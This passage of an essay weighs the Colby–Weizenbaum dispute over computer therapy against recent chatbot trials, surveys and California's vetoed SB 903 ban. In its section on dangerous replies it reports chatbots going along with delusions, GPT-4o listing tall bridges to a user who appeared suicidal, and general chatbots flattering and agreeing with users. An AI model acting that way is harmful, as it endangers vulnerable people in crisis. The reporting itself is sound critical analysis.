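Colby later developed a treatment program, Overcoming Depression, which combined lessons in cognitive therapy with typed conversation, but it received little formal testing. Selmi and colleagues, who had been developing computer therapy since the early 1980s, produced more useful evidence in 1990. They randomly assigned 36 people with depression to cognitive behavioral therapy from a computer, the same therapy from a human, or a waiting list. Both treated groups improved more than the waiting list, and the researchers found no difference between computer and therapist, though with about a dozen people in each group they could easily have missed one. Still, the trial compared the computer with both a human therapist and no treatment. Both comparisons are needed to address the dispute, and the two better-known chatbot trials since then made only one of them.

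Woebot delivered cognitive behavioral therapy through chat on the user's phone. People wrote its lines in advance and software chose among them, so it worked more like PARRY than ChatGPT. In 2017 Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile randomly assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to either Woebot or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, while anxiety had fallen in both. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. The company closed the app in June 2025, largely, she said, because of the cost and difficulty of getting authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

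An e-book is a somewhat tougher comparison than no treatment because it controls for the feeling of having received some help, though not for the effect of getting attention from something that replies. Two weeks is also too short to learn whether the improvement lasts.

Therabot is a generative chatbot, which composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of it in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited. Symptoms fell more among Therabot's users, by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations depending on the condition and the time of measurement. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and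 researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. The users also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. But the trial didn't include a group treated by human therapists, so it can't show that Therabot works as well as they do.

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is. People who know that their turn is coming may put off other things that would have helped them, and they don't get the lift that comes from starting something new. The Dartmouth team also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a reply was unsafe or a participant seemed to be in danger. The trial therefore tested a program under human supervision, which is close to the arrangement Colby proposed in 1966.

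By late 2026 these results had not led to an accepted treatment. That November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and policy for the US Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care and that experts thought it too early to substitute one for professional care. Some companies say they have run or are running randomized trials. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with AI chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves, and suggests that Congress fund longer studies.

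More trials of this kind would not satisfy Weizenbaum, because he granted that machine therapy might relieve symptoms. *The algorithmic patient* restates part of his worry as the "Turing Trap", the temptation to judge a machine's therapy by whether it reproduces the measurable results of human therapy. The warning is fair, but Colby's side must first show that programs relieve symptoms, since there would be little to argue about if they didn't.

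### Dangerous replies

A trial can have a good average result even if a few conversations go very badly. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues tested language models for bad replies directly. They gave the models descriptions of people with different conditions and found more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression. They also wrote messages that a suicidal or deluded person might send a therapist, and compared the models' replies with guidelines for therapists. Some models went along with delusions. In one test, a person who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, and GPT-4o listed some (Moen, *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, 2026). Human therapists who answered the same messages did much better. Commercial therapy chatbots did worse than the general models, according to The Express Tribune's *Stanford study warns AI chatbots fall short on mental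 health support* (2025).

A likely cause, described by GAO, is that general-purpose chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, and no single setting turns this off. Agreement may be welcome and harmless after a hard day, but it could be dangerous for a patient like the ones in Colby's experiments, who believed that the Hell's Angels had a contract out on him. This is another reason to distrust ratings of single replies, because readers can judge whether a reply sounds caring but may not know whether the belief it supports is true.

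Newer models handle some kinds of message better than older ones did, but not all. Moore and colleagues found that larger and more recent models had the same problems. Later in 2025, researchers from Stanford and from Common Sense Media, an organization concerned with young people and technology, spent four months testing chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI (Klein, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, 2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) concludes that the chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before but could not safely handle the full range of conditions. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reports on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

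Building a chatbot for mental health doesn't guarantee safety either. Moen, who writes for the maker of a mental health app and so has a stake in the matter, cites a published test of 29 mental health chatbots in which none fully met the standard for responding to a crisis. These tests use different messages and standards, so it is hard to measure progress by comparing them. The models that Common Sense Media tested are also more than a year old. The most obvious failures have probably become rarer. The harder cases are those in which the person never mentions suicide, or the chatbot recognizes the danger but does too little about it.

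### Compared with what?

Many people are using chatbots for mental health advice without waiting for the trials. GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 did so in 2025. This is consistent with a survey that McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) ran that November for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, which found 19.2% of 1,009 respondents, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026). Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) describes an earlier survey that found about one in eight, so use is probably growing fast. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* puts the figure for adults at 24% of a representative sample of 2,000. McBain's survey did not distinguish therapy chatbots from general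 ones such as ChatGPT, and this matters a good deal because the trials tested therapy chatbots.

The shortage that Colby complained of persists. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes chatbot use partly to a lack of providers and to insurance that leaves many people without options.

For such people, a waiting list is roughly the right comparison, and the evidence supports Colby. A purpose-built program monitored by staff can relieve depression and anxiety over a few weeks in adults who volunteer for a trial. This is much stronger evidence than he had in 1966. It is weaker for the patients he had in mind, because neither the Woebot nor the Therabot trial took place in a psychiatric hospital, and very ill people are more likely to send the messages that chatbots handle worst.

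The argument also assumes that the person has nobody else. Surveys of use don't establish how many users are in that position, and some are not. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist. One case can't show that the chatbot caused her death, or that she would otherwise have told someone. But she had a therapist, so a waiting list is the wrong comparison in a trial for people in her position. Researchers would need to find out whether people who already have human help tell their therapists less once they have a chatbot to talk to.

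## How historians, ethicists and lawmakers judge the two positions

Most writers who take sides between Colby and Weizenbaum do so without this kind of evidence. Pamela McCorduck came to agree with Colby in the 1960s, before anyone had properly tested computer therapy. Weizenbaum's recent defenders care more about the power of computers and the companies that own them than about treating depression. Lawmakers have gone furthest, with seven US states banning AI therapy chatbots by November 2026. Weizenbaum would have wanted much the same, although supporters of a similar bill in California mostly cited safety and licensing.

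### McCorduck's case for Colby

McCorduck writes that she might have sided with Weizenbaum on first feelings alone. But she was learning at Stanford to reason through such questions, and Colby's reply about people with nobody to listen to them persuaded her. The contrast between feeling and reasoning is a little unfair to Weizenbaum, since Bruce Buchanan laid out Weizenbaum's objection as two premises and a conclusion.

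McCorduck had also watched a person confide in a program. When the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov visited Stanford, he asked to see Colby's therapy program and typed that he was tired from traveling and being away from home. The program replied, "Tell me about your family." As McCorduck and others watched, Yershov described his worries about his wife and children. The editors who introduce her account write that she recognized a connection between two minds, one human and one artificial. But a program can produce a stock invitation like that without having a mind, so the scene is much better evidence that a program can get a person talking than that two minds connected.

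In a note, McCorduck cites Woebot as a later example, describing it as part computer and part human therapist, for people who couldn't afford conventional therapy. That description is closer to Colby's 1966 plan than to the scripted app tested in the 2017 trial.

Her other examples support a different argument. Ellie, a program from a Los Angeles institute meant to help former soldiers with post-traumatic stress, seemed to overcome many patients' reluctance to tell a human therapist the truth. Decades earlier, the Kaiser Foundation had found that people could be more candid with computers about ordinary medical questions because they didn't feel judged. If so, a program might be useful even where therapists are plentiful, which doesn't follow from the shortage argument. But candor helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and the woman who was candid with ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts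 kept them from her therapist.

### Weizenbaum's recent defenders

David Berry, a member of the team that studies ELIZA's archives, takes Weizenbaum's side in *The Limits of Computation* (2023). He wants society to decide which problems are suitable for computers, a question he explicitly separates from what an algorithm can technically do. In his reading, Weizenbaum objected to the pretense of sympathy. A conversation that might have changed both people becomes alienating when a program following instructions replaces one of them.

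Berry also quotes a passage from the 1976 book in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may even get some right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This adds to the dehumanization objection because it faults the grounds of the judgment, regardless of how the patient comes to see himself. A defender of Colby could answer that doctors already rely on blood tests, which involve no human judgment of the patient either. Weizenbaum would presumably have replied that a blood count doesn't depend on what the patient meant by something he said.

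Elsewhere in the book, Weizenbaum was more cautious. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* (2024), a reassessment of the book, quotes him as saying that we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, "since we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". The word "now" allows for the prohibition to end someday, which "always and necessarily" rules out. People who cite Weizenbaum in favor of a ban could therefore mean a temporary one or a permanent one.

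The magazine opens with a post by OpenAI's head of safety, who had talked to ChatGPT's voice mode about stress and felt "heard & warm". She wrote that she had never tried therapy but that this was probably it. The post is easy to satirize, as the magazine suggests, but she was describing a real benefit, even if she was wrong to call it therapy. Feeling heard best explained the relief from loneliness in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

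Neither defense says much about Colby. Berry mentions him once, as the designer of PARRY, which he calls a competing system. But PARRY simulated a patient, and Berry leaves out Colby's therapy program, which did compete. The New Republic doesn't name Colby. The opponents it cites are the astronomer Carl Sagan and unnamed "colleagues" who foresaw cheap automated therapy for everyone. Neither piece mentions the state hospital patients Colby had in mind, and this omission makes it easier to agree with Weizenbaum.

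The magazine gives a fuller picture of Weizenbaum than the usual story of an inventor frightened by his own program. He had been through years of psychoanalysis, suffered from depression and once attempted suicide, so he knew what it was like to need help. On a panel at Davos two months before he died in 2008, he said of an artificial companion, "She was never a child. She has no history." His remark is close to the one argument in his book that Lederberg accepted, that compassion and judgment draw on having lived a human life.

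The magazine also calls Weizenbaum a "cranky prophet" who seemed lonely in his dissent. He may have been lonely at MIT, but Berry notes that he named six writers who shared his concern about the unchecked advance of science and technology, among them Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Mumford read Weizenbaum's whole book before it came out. From Arendt, Weizenbaum took the complaint that policymakers "did not judge; they calculated", and he saw machine therapy as another case of calculation replacing judgment. This may explain why he wrote so little about waiting lists. His argument was about modern society, and he wouldn't have seen a shortage of therapists in one country as a reason to give it up.

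Interest in Weizenbaum has grown again with the publication of *Inventing ELIZA*. According to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026), Gleick discussed the book alongside Sherry Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy*. Michael Hiltzik of the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted in MIT News' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966* (2026), thinks Weizenbaum's alarm matters more now than Weizenbaum could have imagined, because the technological elite has far more power and is more determined to use technology for its own commercial interests. Colby's 1966 paper described a system for hospitals and clinics, so a critic could accept Hiltzik's view of companies and still want a public hospital to run such a system.

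### An ethics paper's version of the dispute

Writers on ethics often introduce discussions of present-day chatbots with the dispute, and they sometimes get it wrong. In *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health*, De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar (2023) write that Weizenbaum created ELIZA to comment on how irreplaceable human interaction is in mental health support. In their account, people in distress then found the program useful, some professionals proposed using chatbots on a larger scale, and a shocked Weizenbaum replied that "no humane therapy of any kind" could or should be done by a program.

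The surviving evidence suggests instead that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study conversation. The order of events is also doubtful, because Colby's proposal came only a month after the ELIZA paper, too soon to be a response to a crowd of patients whom ELIZA had helped. These mistakes matter because they make it look as if ELIZA demonstrated that human contact is irreplaceable and careless professionals ignored the result, when a program that rephrases people's sentences can't demonstrate that.

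The rest of the paper's discussion of therapy doesn't depend on this history. De Choudhury and colleagues repeat Colby's argument about the shortage of therapists, with modern figures: more than half of US counties have no psychiatrist, and in one survey 60% of mental health professionals had no openings for new patients. But they also point out that chatbots can't read a patient's face or draw on emotional experience of their own, and may fail to recognize distress. They fear these limits will weaken the therapeutic alliance, the bond of trust between patient and therapist, which helps predict whether therapy works.

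Researchers can test that worry because it is about results. Therabot's users reported a strong bond with it, which is evidence against the worry, at least over four weeks. But Weizenbaum could reply that a strong bond with a machine is just what he was afraid of. The phrase "can or should" therefore covers two claims that need different evidence.

The paper also describes a case that counts more directly against Colby's position. The US National Eating Disorders Association introduced a chatbot soon after its helpline volunteers tried to unionize and the helpline closed. In June 2023 the association had to shut the chatbot down because it was giving users advice on dieting and weight loss. The supplier had added an AI component without the administrators' knowledge. "Better than no help" is a poor defense of the chatbot because the association had just taken away a helpline where people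 could talk to a human being.

### California's attempt at a ban

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. California nearly joined them with SB 903, a bill that shows lawmakers can turn Weizenbaum's "should not" into a rule for reasons very different from his.

According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*, the bill would have barred people and companies from offering or advertising therapy provided by a companion chatbot in California. Licensed professionals could still have used AI for limited administrative or supplementary work, but would have needed a client's consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. The AI could not have interacted with clients independently or made therapeutic decisions.

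Colby's plan would have failed this test because no therapist could follow several hundred conversations an hour. The bill would have let therapists use computers mainly as assistants.

Supporters of SB 903 gave several reasons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), cited overreliance on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight, and tragic outcomes after some companion chatbots purported to give therapeutic advice. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, in *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), was concerned about chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors and psychologists. CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. The character also describes its own body language in italics, which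 DOCTOR did not do.

Professional self-interest may also have played a part. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists among the sponsors. Their members know far more about therapy than most legislators, but they could lose clients to a cheap chatbot.

Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, gave the reason closest to Weizenbaum's. In *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, his office said the bill would promote "human-centered care". It also acknowledged that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla thus agreed with Colby that providers were scarce but rejected computer therapy as the remedy.

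The difference between these reasons and Weizenbaum's will matter more if chatbots improve. A program that handled emergencies reliably and never posed as a psychologist would resolve most of the committees' complaints, giving lawmakers grounds to repeal a ban. Weizenbaum's objection would still apply, because he thought computers should not be used as therapists even if they could do the job well.

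LegiScan's *CA SB903* records that the bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a different bill, which restricted children's access to chatbots, because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. His reason in 2026 may have been different, since SB 903 was about therapy and applied to adults too.

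California relies instead on disclosure and protections for children. In October 2025, as Newsday reported, Newsom signed a law requiring platforms to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), another law, SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. It also allows a child who suffers actual harm from a violation to sue, or a parent to sue on the child's behalf.

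### Ban, supervise or disclose

**Prohibition.** The lack of accountability is a stronger argument for a ban than a list of bad replies, which better software might shorten. In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum warned that "no human is any longer responsible" for what a machine says, which leaves people no basis for challenging it. A patient can complain about a licensed therapist to a board that can revoke the license. A chatbot that calls itself a psychologist benefits from people's trust in licensing without being subject to it.

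But the law could hold the operator responsible instead of a clinician. SB 1119 does this through audits and lawsuits, and a state could do the same for adults. A ban also doesn't add any therapists. People who lose a therapy app may turn to a general chatbot, which a rule against offering or advertising therapy probably wouldn't cover if nobody sells it as therapy. It's unclear how harmful that would be, since the general models did better in Moore and colleagues' tests.

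Vargas (2026) reports in *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* that therapists and AI developers who spoke about SB 903 saw a role for the technology as a support tool. "Supervised use" of AI can mean either that a program talks to patients while clinicians watch, as in the Therabot trial, or that a person talks to patients while a program helps.

The Therabot results are the best reason to allow programs to talk to patients under supervision, but supervision takes up clinicians' time, which is already scarce. Clinicians who read every conversation can treat few more patients with the program than without it. If they read only the conversations the software flags, they may miss a suicidal patient who never mentions suicide.

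Programs that help people do the listening avoid some of this difficulty. De Choudhury and colleagues describe HAILEY, which suggests more empathetic wording to peer supporters, who help people in distress but aren't their therapists. The supporters used the suggestions well without relying on them too heavily, and felt more capable afterward. A tool like this might increase the number of people able to listen, which would partly answer Colby's complaint while keeping a person in the conversation, as Weizenbaum wanted. But better-worded replies and more confident supporters don't show that the people in distress recovered, and someone who is very ill needs more than peer support.

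**Open use.** Supporters of letting people use chatbots freely, with disclosure and crisis safeguards, can appeal to adults' right to choose whom or what they confide in. Some people may want a listener who can't think less of them. De Choudhury and colleagues report that some users of online forums believe ChatGPT saved their lives in moments of despair. These reports can't establish what would have happened otherwise, but lawmakers who want to take chatbots away should have an answer for these users.

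Disclosure can stop users from believing that a human is typing the replies, but it can't do much to prevent attachment. Weizenbaum's secretary and Yershov both knew they were using a computer and confided in it anyway. Crisis safeguards matter more, but Nix reported that chatbots still often fail to refer people to help.

Federal authorization might offer a middle course between a ban and open use, since a company would have to show that its program was safe and effective before selling it as treatment. But no mental health chatbot had FDA authorization by November 2026, and the cost of seeking it gives companies an incentive to avoid medical claims. A company that doesn't claim its chatbot treats depression may be able to offer much the same conversation without a demanding review.
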